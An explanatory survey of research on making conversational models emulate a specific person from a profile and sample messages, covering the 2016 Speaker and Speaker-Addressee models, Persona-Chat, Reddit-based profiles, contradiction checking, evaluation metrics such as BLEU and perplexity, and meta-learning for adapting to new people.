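# Emulating a Specific Person in Conversation from a Profile and Sample Dialogue

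## What it means to emulate a person not known in advance

To emulate a person in conversation is to generate what they would have said, in the way they would have said it. Chatbots have played characters since the 1960s. ELIZA played a psychotherapist in 1966 and PARRY played a paranoid patient in the 1970s, but neither character was a specific person. *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016), by a group working at Microsoft, set a much harder ultimate goal in its conclusion. The goal was a system that could start from anyone's profile, even that of a person "whose identity is not known in advance", and produce dialogue that accurately matches how this person responds, as well as their other notable traits.

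They called the gains from the paper's models, which learned one vector (a list of numbers) for each speaker, "not spectacular". But they wrote that the goal "does not seem too far-fetched", given a large enough training corpus with a rich enough variety of speakers. Jiwei Li, the first author, repeated the passage word for word in his Stanford dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020).

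The goal makes three separate demands, and a system can meet one or two of them and still miss the third.

The input is only a profile, and Li and colleagues did not say how much a profile holds. *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots* (Sutcliffe, 2024) defines it as a set of pieces of information about a person that can guide a chatbot's responses, which covers nearly anything. Persona-Chat, the best-known dataset of chatbot personas, describes each person in five short sentences about family, pets and hobbies. At the other extreme, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) used a 2,400-word autobiography, a personality questionnaire and 434,085 messages, all from one man. A list of facts shows almost nothing about how somebody talks, so the realistic version of the task adds a sample of the person's own conversation. A system that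 needs a smaller sample can serve more people.

The target is the person to be emulated, and a target is unseen if none of their data was used to train the system. A system that can speak only for people in its training data cannot emulate unseen targets. A system that must be trained again for each new person can, but this takes extra computation. The condition that the corpus include many kinds of speaker probably belongs here too, because a new person should then resemble someone already in it.

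The emulation must also be accurate, not just consistent. A chatbot that always gives the same age and hometown has a coherent persona (the character a conversational system presents), but that persona may not match any real person. Checking accuracy requires comparing the chatbot with the person it emulates. Accuracy also depends on the conversation partner, since people write differently to a sister than to a manager. Li and colleagues allowed for this by describing a persona as adaptive, with different facets for different partners.

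### Four things an emulation can get right or wrong

Suppose the target is a nurse called Nadia.

- Style: she texts in lower case, drops the full stop and rarely goes past one line.
- Facts: she has a brother called Tom and moved to Leeds in 2019.
- Opinions: she thinks zoos should close.
- Judgement: a friend asks whether to quit his job with nothing lined up, which she has never discussed in writing, and she would tell him to save three months' rent first.

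Researchers divide these layers in different ways. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for imitating people from their past writing, lists six abilities. Three concern style: word choice, tone and sentence structure. The others are memory recall, consistency of opinion and logical reasoning, the closest of the six to judgement. Annotators chose one main ability for each test item but could mark several as present, because the layers overlap in real messages. For example, "nah zoos are grim" shows both opinion and style. *IMPersona* (2025), a study of models that impersonate individuals, used separate prompts for personal knowledge (a favourite vacation) and for style (a debate about pineapple on pizza). Personality, which Wellyanto and colleagues treat as a separate category, runs across the layers, with humour showing up mostly in style and caution mostly in judgement.

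The layers should be kept apart because a person's messages contain different amounts of evidence for each. Every message Nadia has ever sent is evidence of her style, but Tom's name may come up only twice in ten years, and her view on zoos may appear once, in a joke. The advice about the job appears nowhere because the situation is new, so a system can only infer it from everything else. More messages should therefore help with style quickly and with facts slowly, and only experiments can show how much they help with judgement.

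### The machinery

Nearly all systems that have attempted this are built around a language model. *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. To write, the program draws a word from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large language model does this using thousands of preceding words.

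Training sets the model's weights, the many adjustable numbers inside it. The training program runs through a huge body of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Developers then usually continue training on examples of instructions and good responses, which gives the model the manner of a helpful assistant. Any emulation has to depart from that default manner.

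A prompt is the text that the model receives and continues. It can hold instructions, a profile, or a hundred of Nadia's old messages. It affects what the model computes only while it is in view, and it does not change the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on chosen data, such as one person's messages.

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a passage. The course notes in LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* give the essential property: words with similar meanings get lists that lie close together. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings q and d is the cosine of the angle between them,

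cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. The same device works for people. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers, learned in training, that stands for one speaker.

For retrieval, the system cuts the target's stored records into passages and computes an embedding for each. When a message arrives, it finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the conversation so far and puts them in the prompt. If a friend mentions a wedding, the search should turn up what Nadia wrote about Tom's. Wellyanto and colleagues' system fetched 50 passages for every reply, and these took up about 25,000 of the roughly 31,000 tokens in its prompt.

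Prompting and retrieval suit the unseen person well, since neither needs any training for a newcomer.

### Two neighbouring tasks

A large literature on "persona" and "personalization" addresses problems other than emulating a specific person. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides it into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user. Wellyanto and colleagues similarly distinguish agents customized for a person from agents that replicate the person. For example, an assistant customized for Nadia, who is vegetarian, would leave steak out of its dinner suggestions, while a replica of Nadia would grumble about an invitation to a steakhouse but accept it, if that is what she would do.

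A personal assistant and a replica of Nadia may run on the same message history, but they succeed under different conditions. The assistant does well if it pleases her, while the replica does well if it matches her, even when she is curt, mistaken or dull. The terminology is also inconsistent. Sutcliffe found authors using "personality" in one paragraph and "persona" for the same concept in the next, and gave up on separating them. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, groups digital clones and personal assistants as individualized personas, so a result about that category may concern either one.

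The same survey separates individualized personas from character personas, which are celebrities, historical figures and fictional characters. This distinction matters more for the 2016 goal. A model's training text includes so much about Socrates that a one-line prompt is enough to draw on it, but it includes nothing about Nadia. In a later chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin note that private material such as personal email was "(hopefully)" never in the web text used for training. An emulation of her therefore has to rely on the profile and the sample messages, or on guesses about people like her.

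A convincing imitation of Socrates is weak evidence that a model can emulate ordinary people. Du and colleagues tested models on social media users, members of Telegram chat groups and characters from eight Project Gutenberg novels, and on average the models did best on the novels. They suggest that real interaction is harder because it is dynamic and requires consistency over a long time. But the novels may well have been in the models' training data, which would produce the same pattern.

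### How to score an emulation

Du and colleagues write the task down formally. There is a history H of things the target has said, a new message s, and the reply r* that the target really gave. A model M produces its own reply from H and s, and the score is

Score = f(M(H, s), r*),

where f measures similarity. Most of the disagreement in the field is about f.

The oldest way to score a generated reply is by its overlap with the real one. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that a generated text shares with a human one. Li and colleagues used it with a single real reply for each message, because extra replies would have to come from other people and would blur the persona they were testing. But a message can have many good replies. On an older Twitter dataset with up to ten human replies per message, they found that a human reply scored only 6.08% against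 the others. A low BLEU score is therefore weak evidence that a single reply is bad, though a difference between two systems over thousands of replies can be meaningful.

Perplexity avoids the problem of matching words, because it asks how probable the model made the reply that the target actually gave. For a reply of n words it is

Perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gave every word a probability of 1/40 would have a perplexity of 40, and lower is better. A more recent option is to have another language model grade the similarity. Du and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate replies from 1 to 5 on opinion, logic and style. GPT-5 was also one of the models rated, and it scored highest with 2.13, which is still low on that scale. Part of its lead could come from a bias toward its own writing style.

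Scoring by held-out answers means setting aside some of the target's answers, building the emulation from the rest, and checking its predictions against the ones set aside. For multiple-choice questions the score is accuracy, and random guessing gets 25% with four options. For survey scales it is usually a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which models given more than 500 of a person's survey answers reached an average correlation of 0.20 with that person's other responses. This kind of score suits opinions and some kinds of judgement, but it measures almost nothing about style. The highest achievable score is also below 100%, because people do not always give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

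The remaining method is identification by human judges. Usually, a judge talks with two candidates and picks which one is real. If the emulation is perfect, the judge can only guess, so it wins about half the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used this design to test whether machines could pass as human in general. Interrogators simultaneously chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, they chose it as the human 73% of the time. A figure above half means that the judges found the machine more convincing than the real human beside it. For a specific target such as Nadia, it would mean that the emulation was a caricature that fitted the judges' idea of her better than she did.

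A 50% win rate can also come from inattentive judges. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, which won only 23% of its games, so the interrogators could evidently spot a bad imitation. Small samples make a result near 50% harder to interpret. Over 20 judgements, guessing will often give anything from about 28% to 72%, while over the 254 games that GPT-4.5 played with its persona, the range shrinks to roughly 44% to 56%. The 50% benchmark applies only when a judge chooses between two partners. When a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human, the result should be compared with how often real people pass, which was 66% in an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen.

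Very few people can judge whether a chatbot sounds like a particular private person, though anyone can judge whether it seems human or sounds like Socrates. In a 2016 study by Li and colleagues, the paid judges could not be expected to know the ordinary Twitter users being emulated, so they rated only whether a model's answers were consistent with one another. Later studies recruited friends and family instead. The choice of judges matters. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), strangers picked some generated replies more often than the target's real ones, while acquaintances picked the real ones most often.

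Even friends attend to only part of a person. Wellyanto and colleagues had ten groups of three acquaintances take turns imitating one another in text chats, then asked how they had told who was who. Of twelve kinds of signal, most groups relied on four: word choice, small habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of conscientiousness and extraversion. Values and preferences hardly came up. Judges like these could accept an emulation of Nadia that got her view of zoos wrong.

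## 2016: one learned vector for each speaker

Li and colleagues began with a fault in the chatbots of the day, which gave inconsistent answers to questions about themselves. When they asked a model they had trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation where it lived, it answered Los Angeles, but it answered Madrid when asked which city and England when asked which country. It answered that it was born in Canada but grew up in Texas. It gave its age as 16 or 18 depending on the wording of the question, and its field of study as either psychology or English literature. *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) had reported the same fault in a model trained on film subtitles, which answered that it was a lawyer when asked for its job and a doctor when asked what it did.

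The trouble comes from the training data, which mixes the words of thousands of people. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) gives the example of "how old are you?", to which the data may hold the answers 23, 27 and 40, each right for somebody. A model trained to predict all three from the same question spreads its probability over them. The program then picks the most probable reply, which Li and colleagues call a consensus response of everyone in the data. Since the input does not identify who is answering, a small change in the question can make a different speaker's answer the most probable. Translation has much less of this problem, because a sentence in one language has only a few good versions in another.

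Earlier systems had avoided this by building one character at a time. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and applied a rule to transform the sentence, and PARRY added variables that tracked the simulated patient's emotional state. *Teaching Machines to Converse* points out that the number of rules grows rapidly as such a system gets more sophisticated, and someone would have to write a new set for each person. In *All the World's a Stage*, Lin and Walker took a statistical approach, counting linguistic features in the lines of 7,400 film characters from 862 scripts so that a role-playing game could generate dialogue in a similar style. Most character dialogue in interactive stories was still written by hand, according to Walker, Lin and Sawyer (2012) in *An Annotated Corpus of Film Dialogue for Learning and Characterizing Character Style*. Feature counts also describe only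 how a character talks, so they can't record facts such as where the character lives.

### The Speaker Model

The first of the two models in the 2016 paper, the Speaker Model, is an ordinary conversation model with one extra input.

The ordinary model is a sequence-to-sequence model made of two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an encoder and a decoder. An LSTM processes text one word at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The encoder reads the incoming message, and the decoder starts from the encoder's final state and writes the reply word by word.

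At each word, the decoder of the Speaker Model receives three lists of K numbers: its own previous state hₜ₋₁, the embedding eₜ of the word it has just written, and the vector v of the person whose reply it is generating. It joins them end to end and multiplies them by a large table of weights, W:

[iₜ, fₜ, oₜ, lₜ] = [σ, σ, σ, tanh] applied to W · [hₜ₋₁, eₜ, v]

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · lₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

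Here cₜ is a running memory and lₜ is new material for it. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so each of the three gates sets a proportion. The gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory stays, iₜ how much new material enters, and oₜ how much of the memory shows up in the new state hₜ. The model uses hₜ to compute a score for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The only change to the architecture is that adding the speaker vector v increases the number of columns in W from 2K to 3K. The encoder doesn't receive v, so it processes a message the same way regardless of who is answering.

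The program stores the speaker vectors in a look-up table with one row for each person. To generate a reply as a given user, it feeds in that user's row at every word.

The rows start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. Suppose a user called Rob wrote "England" at some point in a reply, and the model had given that word a probability of 0.20. The prediction error is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the model would reduce this error, and the training program moves each number slightly in that direction. If the changes raise the probability to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.39.

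Every speaker's replies adjust W and the word embeddings, but only Rob's replies adjust Rob's row. W therefore tends to capture what speakers have in common, while Rob's row captures what helps to predict his replies in particular, which could be dialect, age, favourite topics or home country. Li and colleagues did not label these attributes, which would have been very expensive, but found that the model still grouped users by some of them.

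This grouping lets the model answer questions for which it has no direct evidence. Take two users, Ann and Ben, who both sound distinctly British. In the training data, somebody asks Ann where she lives and she answers "in the UK". Nobody asks Ben, but he and Ann write similar replies, so training pushes their vectors toward similar values, and W maps those vectors to nearly equal outputs. When a user asks the model where Ben lives, it gives "UK" a high probability because of Ann's answer.

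It is a clever way around missing data, but it is also a guess. If Ben is a Londoner who moved to Madrid, the model will be wrong about where he lives because he sounds British. Neighbours can't supply facts that don't correlate with a way of talking, such as a brother's name.

One further step affects the results. Models like this one tend to answer "I don't know" to almost anything, since that reply is plausible after almost any question. So the program generates up to 200 candidate replies of at most 20 words, and then ranks each candidate R to the message M by

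log p(R | M, v) + λ log p(M | R) + γ |R|,

where |R| is the reply's length. The middle term comes from a second model that works backwards, from replies to messages. "I don't know" scores badly there, because it gives hardly any clue to the question that came before it. The backward model uses no speaker information. Researchers call this criterion maximum mutual information.

### A vector for the listener as well

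People adjust their style to whoever they are talking to. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, had shown this for Twitter, using 215,000 conversations between 2,200 pairs of users. They looked at words that reflect style more than topic, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. People who talk to each other may simply be alike, so the researchers used timing to separate adaptation from similarity, since a person can adapt to a message only after receiving it. They found that users did adapt, and that often one partner influenced the other's style more than the reverse.

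The Speaker Model misses all of this, since it gives a person the same vector in every conversation. In the sitcom *Friends*, one of the sources of data for the 2016 paper, Ross talks to his sister Monica differently from how he talks to Rachel, his on-and-off girlfriend. The Speaker-Addressee Model therefore replaces v with a combination of two vectors. For speaker A answering addressee B,

V(A, B) = tanh(W₁ · v(A) + W₂ · v(B)),

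where W₁ and W₂ are two more tables of learned weights. The rest of the decoder is unchanged. Because W₁ and W₂ differ, V(Ross, Rachel) is not the same as V(Rachel, Ross), which leaves room for lopsided relationships.

Ideally, the training data would show each speaker in conversation with many different people, but few corpora do. Li and colleagues again relied on similarities between speakers. If Ross never talks to some character, a person similar to Ross may have talked to someone similar to that character. A weakness of the formula is that it has no parameters specific to a pair of speakers. Inside the tanh, Ross contributes the same amount whoever he is addressing, and Rachel contributes the same amount whoever is addressing her. The model can therefore capture anything peculiar to the two of them only through the nonlinear steps applied to that sum.

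The sample output fits this reading. When Emily, a character from *Friends*, asks "Do you love me?", Sheldon and Penny from *The Big Bang Theory* both answer "Of course, I love you, Emily." Rachel answers Ross with "Of course I love you" and a stage direction in which she kisses him. Chandler tells Monica that he wants to marry her, which is right for the show. The model matches its replies to the addressee's name and sometimes gender, but every speaker in the examples says yes.

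### The data and the scores

For the Speaker Model, Li and colleagues collected Twitter conversations from the first half of 2012, keeping users who had taken part in at least 60 three-turn exchanges. This gave 74,003 users and 24,725,711 sequences of context, message and reply. The paper reports an average of 92 turns per user, but these totals work out to about 334 sequences each, and it doesn't explain the difference. The development and test sets each contained 4,000 conversations from the same users over the three months from July. Training took about a month on one graphics processor.

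The Twitter data identified only the person replying, so the researchers trained the Speaker-Addressee Model on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, which had 13 main characters and 69,565 turns. That is far too little text for a model to learn English from, so they first trained a plain model on 60 to 70 million lines of film subtitles and then continued training on the scripts.

| | No speaker vector | Speaker Model | Speaker-Addressee Model |
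|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, perplexity | 47.2 | 42.2 | |
| Twitter, BLEU, ranked by probability alone | 0.92% | 1.12% | |
| Twitter, BLEU, with the backward model | 1.41% | 1.66% | |
| Television, perplexity | 27.3 | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| Television, BLEU, ranked by probability alone | 1.60% | 1.82% | 1.83% |
| Television, BLEU, with the backward model | 1.70% | 1.90% | 1.88% |

The fall in perplexity on Twitter, measured on the development set, means that the typical probability of the word the person actually wrote rose from 2.1% to 2.4%. Perplexities from different kinds of text aren't comparable. Vinyals and Le got 17 on film subtitles and 8 on chats with an IT helpdesk, where the staff's lines are far more predictable than tweets.

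For each length n, usually from one word to four, BLEU finds the share Pₙ of the n-word runs in the generated replies that also occur in the real ones. The score is then

BLEU = b · exp(Σ βₙ log Pₙ),

which is a weighted geometric mean of these shares, multiplied by a penalty b for replies that are too short. The speaker vector raised it by 21.7% in relative terms without the backward model. With it, the paper prints a gain of 11.7%, but the two scores work out at 17.7%.

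Those percentages are gains on low scores. The backward model, which has no information about the speaker, raised BLEU from 0.92% to 1.41% by itself. That is more than twice the gain from the speaker vector, so reducing bland replies helped more than identifying the speaker. In the television data, adding the addressee made almost no difference, which Li and colleagues suspected was because the dataset was small.

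It's also unclear how much a gain in BLEU is worth. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), someone suggests going to see a movie, and the real reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model that answers "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" scores 0, although the answer is sensible. This is unfair to a general chatbot and less unfair to an emulation, since the real person did turn the film down. But "no way, cinema bores me, fancy a run?" would also score 0, even though it means the same as the real reply.

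The 2016 paper defends BLEU by citing *ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015), earlier work by several members of the same team. *ΔBLEU* compared BLEU with human ratings on blocks of 100 replies. The rank correlation was 0.26 with only one real reply for each message, as in the Twitter data here. It reached 0.48 only with a modified score that used many replies, each rated by people. Liu and colleagues, using only 100 rated replies, found a linear correlation on Twitter of 0.14 for four-word BLEU, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.39 for the two-word version. *Multi-Task Learning for Speaker-Role Adaptation in Neural Conversation Models* (Luan, Brockett and colleagues, 2017), from the same Microsoft group, answered that the correlation rises substantially when computed over larger sets of text.

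The BLEU gains probably reflect a real improvement, because perplexity also improved, but their size is not very informative. The raters in both validation studies judged whether a reply was suitable, not whether a particular person would have sent it.

### What the human judges saw

The human evaluation tested consistency, because inconsistent answers had motivated the project. Li and colleagues wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?". Answering England and London would be consistent, but answering UK and Chicago would not. They collected answers for 20 randomly chosen users per pair, 480 pairs of answers in all, and the corresponding answers from the model without speaker vectors. Five paid judges compared the two systems side by side and scored which was more consistent.

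Excluding ties, the judges favoured the Speaker Model in 56.7% of cases. Counting only clear verdicts, not "somewhat more consistent" ones, it won 6.1% of cases and the baseline won 1.6%. *Teaching Machines to Converse* reports the comparison on a different scale with a maximum of 5, on which the Speaker Model averaged 1.33 and the baseline 0.99.

Most differences were slight, partly because the baseline is hard to beat on consistency. A model that always gives the majority answer contradicts itself less than one might expect, so it can do well without imitating anyone in particular. As the paper notes, "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer to "Are you pregnant?", whereas "I'm pregnant" works only for someone who also says she is a woman.

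In the printed examples, the model consistently describes one user as being from England, living in London, having studied business and being 18, however the questions are worded. Its answers for another user conflict. It gives Indonesia as the hometown and says the user lives in Jakarta, but it answers "Where are you from?" with "England, you?", and it gives the age as 18 and then 16. The model without speaker vectors had also answered "England, you?" to the same question. This is an early instance of the pull toward the default, the tendency of an emulation to answer as the unmodified model would.

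The model's answers for ten more randomly chosen users also varied. The hometowns it generated included Manchester, Liverpool and Los Angeles, one of the jobs was at a gas station, and three of the dinners were spag bol. The data had a bias toward British users. Li and colleagues did not check whether the second user really came from Manchester. They compared the model's output with the users' real words only through perplexity and BLEU scores.

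### No vector for a newcomer

Even with much better scores, the Speaker Model could not have done what its makers ultimately wanted, because it can only represent the 74,003 speakers in its look-up table. Nadia, the nurse in Leeds, is not one of them, and the model has no way to turn her profile into a vector v.

Nobody could write Nadia's vector by hand either, because the numbers get their meaning only from how W uses them. No single position stands for her age, her hometown, or a fact such as "has a brother called Tom."

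The larger and more varied corpus that Li and colleagues hoped for would not have been enough, because the model would still need evidence from Nadia to identify which speakers were her neighbours. Luan and colleagues noted a year later that the method depends on having enough conversational data from each speaker, and that such data is usually hard to get.

A larger Google system from the same year had the same limit. *Conversational Contextual Cues* (Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues, 2016) learned vectors for 400,000 Reddit users from a collection of 2.1 billion comments. The model picked the real reply from a set of candidates instead of writing one, which gives a cleaner measure than BLEU. With 100 candidates, it was right 49.2% of the time from the message alone, 55.5% with up to 25 earlier messages added, 60.5% with the author's vector added instead, and 63.5% with everything together.

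This is better evidence than anything in the Twitter experiments that one vector can hold a useful amount of information about a person. However, that information may not include much about their style. The 99 wrong candidates were random comments from all over Reddit, so knowing that somebody mostly writes about football would rule out many of them.

The least active of those 400,000 users had written 922 comments, and the model had no vectors for anyone else. Al-Rfou and colleagues suggested a way to add a new person, though they did not test it. The program could start with a random vector and adjust it by backpropagation during the conversation, while keeping every other weight in the model fixed. This would require a sample of the person's messages, but the person would not have to be in the original training data.

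## 2017 to 2021: written profiles, message histories and quick adaptation to new people

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers tried to replace the Speaker Model's trained vectors with data that was easier to obtain: a person's posts, a short written description, a few dialogues, or a list of past replies.

### Posts instead of conversations

Luan and colleagues began with people's posts. Many people write far more than they converse, and their blogs, diaries and emails contain plenty of evidence of how they write. But a conversation model learns from pairs of messages and replies, and a diary entry isn't a reply to a message.

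To solve this, they alternated training between ordinary conversation and an autoencoder that ran on the target's own posts. An autoencoder is a network that reads a text and learns to reproduce it. The two tasks had separate encoders but shared the decoder. The posts pushed the decoder toward the target's vocabulary and phrasing, while the conversations kept it able to answer a message.

The conversations came from 7,000 active Twitter users and totalled about 4 million exchanges. The targets were 20 other users with at least 9,000 standalone posts each, whose conversations were used only for development and testing. One version of the method trained a separate model for each target. The other kept speaker vectors, starting each target with a random vector and adjusting it by training on the posts. This is close to what Al-Rfou and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, except that the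 training also changed the decoder's weights.

On the test set, a model with no information about the target had a perplexity of 61.2 and a BLEU score of 1.31%. Separate models had a perplexity of 39.8 and a BLEU score of 1.69%, and the vector version had a perplexity of 43.2 and a BLEU score of 2.25%.

The human evaluation was unusual for this period because it measured resemblance to the target. Judges read five random tweets by the target and two generated replies, then chose the reply that the target was more likely to have written. They preferred the vector version to the baseline by 0.514 to 0.486, a statistically significant difference but barely better than chance. Luan and colleagues suspected that five tweets were often too few to show a style, and noted that different people may well answer a bland message in the same way.

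The gains were large for a technical support worker and for someone who used exclamation marks constantly, but small for people who chatted about daily life. When a customer complains that his new iPod doesn't detect his running sensor, the support worker's emulation asks whether he has tried a different network. Luan and colleagues accepted the irrelevant advice because they were trying to match tone, and the tone was right. Their method treats a person as a writing style, and in its best case, the support worker, that style came largely from the job. Nadia chats about daily life, and the method would need thousands of her posts to emulate her.

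### Five sentences about an invented person

In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, a paper mostly from Facebook's AI research group, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) wanted to make chatbots more engaging. They found speaker vectors hard to interpret, so they described each character in plain text, using no data from any target person. The result was the Persona-Chat dataset.

Crowd workers wrote 1,155 profiles of at least five short sentences each and were told not to include anything about themselves. Other workers rewrote each profile in different words, so that "I am on a diet now" became "I need to lose weight". The researchers then paired workers at random, gave each a random profile to act out, and asked them to chat and get to know each other, which produced 10,907 dialogues.

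The model treats the profile as something to look things up in. Let q be the embedding of the conversation so far and pᵢ the embedding of profile line i. The program computes

q⁺ = q + Σ sᵢ pᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(sim(q, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ)),

and sim is the cosine similarity. If the partner mentions pets, the line about a cat gets a large share sᵢ, so q⁺ moves toward it. The program then scores each candidate reply by its similarity to q⁺, and replies that mention a cat move up.

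When choosing among 20 candidate replies, this model picked the real one 31.8% of the time with no profile, 50.9% with the original profile and 35.4% with the reworded profile. For a model that wrote its own replies, perplexity was 38.1 with no profile, 34.5 with the original and 38.2 with the reworded one. Much of the benefit therefore came from words shared by the profile and the reply, although the rewording also lost some of the original facts.

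The scheme technically solves the newcomer problem, because the model could use test profiles it had never seen without further training. Anyone can write five lines about Nadia and give them to the model.

But one of the profiles describes only an artist with four children who recently got a cat, likes walking for exercise and loves *Game of Thrones*. It gives no name, age, sex or home town, one taste and no other opinions, and no indication of how the artist types. In the sample conversation, the worker playing the artist made up the children's ages and joked that a childless partner gets to keep all the popcorn. The partner's profile included a wife who no longer likes him, and nobody could tell from the artist's five lines how the artist would respond to that. Another worker with the same profile would have produced a different but equally correct artist. Of the four layers of a person,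 the profile covers a few facts and very little opinion.

Sutcliffe calls these profiles random combinations of facts, which are not the same as a personality. He also judges that five sentences are practical and give enough information, and in 2024 he described the scheme as the dominant way of specifying personality in chatbots. Both judgements are reasonable if the aim is a chatbot with a character.

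### Real people, cut down to profiles

Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018), in *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, also from Facebook, applied the scheme to real people. They took 1.7 billion Reddit comments and built each user's profile from sentences that had 4 to 20 words or punctuation marks, contained "I" or "my", and had a verb and at least one noun, pronoun or adjective. This gave profiles for 4.6 million users.

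Their best model picked the real reply out of 100 candidates 69.1% of the time with no profile and 74.4% with up to 100 profile sentences containing "I" or "my". Random sentences by the same user worked almost as well, at 73.8%. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when they kept only the sentences most like Persona-Chat's, so statements such as "I like sport" were no better a guide to someone's next comment than whatever else that person had written.

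The model chose its replies from things other people had said, so a reply could add to or contradict the profile it was given. Given only the line "I was born in London", it answered a question about where it came from with "I'm from London, studying in Scotland." Given "I am a doctor", it chose a reply that described the speaker as a sleep and respiratory therapist.

Mazaré and colleagues also measured how much Persona-Chat differs from ordinary writing. A model trained on Persona-Chat alone picked the real Reddit reply out of 100 candidates only 3% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

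### Why consistency replaced resemblance

Persona-Chat models were not imitating real people, so nobody could check how closely they resembled one. Crowd workers improvised the "real" replies in the dataset, inventing facts and using their own sense of humour. Developers also still wanted to stop chatbots contradicting themselves, and the five lines of a profile gave them specific statements to check replies against.

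Automatic measures of resemblance were also unreliable. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reported on a contest that used Persona-Chat. One measure was F1, which combines the share of generated words that appear in the real reply with the share of the real reply's words that appear in the generated one. The best entrant scored 19.5, but the organisers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6.

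Zhang and colleagues measured consistency by asking people who had chatted with a model to rate it from 1 to 5, giving "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. Their best model scored 3.36 without a profile and 3.44 with one, no real difference given how widely the ratings varied. The same people also guessed which of two profiles their partner had been using. They were right 59% of the time when the model had no profile and 81% when it had one.

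Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, automated the check for contradictions between a reply and a profile. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers reduced each profile line to a triple such as (i, have_pet, dog). Two sentences with the same triple counted as agreeing, and swapping a value, such as "short" for "tall", made a contradiction. A classifier trained on 310,110 sentence pairs was right 88% of the time. Welleck and colleagues used it to rank contradictory replies lower among a chatbot's candidates. In tests about what the character has, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the profile fell from 32.5% to 9.0%.

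That fixes a real problem with chatbots, but it has a serious gap as a measure of emulation, because a reply that fits "I have four children" fits every parent of four. The classifier can't penalise a reply for being too long, too cheerful or nothing like the person. Welleck and colleagues also counted two statements as contradictory if one character would be unlikely to make both, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. Plenty of real people would say both, for example if a friend had invited them to the game.

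The profile guessing test is flawed in a different way, because a model can pass it by reciting its profile. In the ConvAI2 contest, judges recognised the profile of the model entered by the company Hugging Face 98% of the time, against 96% for human partners, which is effectively a tie with 100 conversations per model. But the judges rated their enjoyment of the conversation at 2.68 out of 4 for that model and 3.48 for humans. Dinan and colleagues often saw models repeat profile sentences almost word for word. Users testing the chatbots in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still complained that one of them ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona.

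Models struggled to meet even the lower standard. *Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) tested three recent models on Welleck and colleagues' material and found them highly insensitive to contradictions of their own profiles. *MoCoRP* (2025) still addressed the same problem nearly eight years after Persona-Chat.

### Training a model to adapt quickly

A model can also learn about someone through further training on a sample of their dialogue, but ordinary fine-tuning on only a few dialogues changes it little. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (2019), Lin, Madotto and colleagues adapted a general technique called model-agnostic meta-learning to look for starting weights from which a little training would have a large effect.

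Training has an inner step and an outer step. Let θ be the model's weights, and let L be the usual prediction error, summed over the real replies. The program picks a batch of 16 personas and splits each persona's dialogues into a training part and a validation part. In the inner step, it adapts a temporary copy of the model to each persona p:

θ′ₚ = θ − α ∇L(θ) on p's training dialogues.

In the outer step, it tests each adapted copy on dialogues it has not trained on, and uses the errors to change the original weights:

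θ ← θ − β Σₚ ∇L(θ′ₚ) on p's validation dialogues.

The step sizes were α = 0.01 and β = 0.0003. The outer step takes the gradient with respect to θ, not θ′ₚ. This requires second derivatives, because the program has to work out how a small change in the starting weights would have altered the inner step and, through it, the final error. Ordinary training looks for weights that do well on everyone without adaptation, whereas this procedure optimizes θ only for how well each copy does after adapting. After the outer step, the program discards the temporary copies. For a new person, it starts from θ and fine-tunes on whatever dialogues are available.

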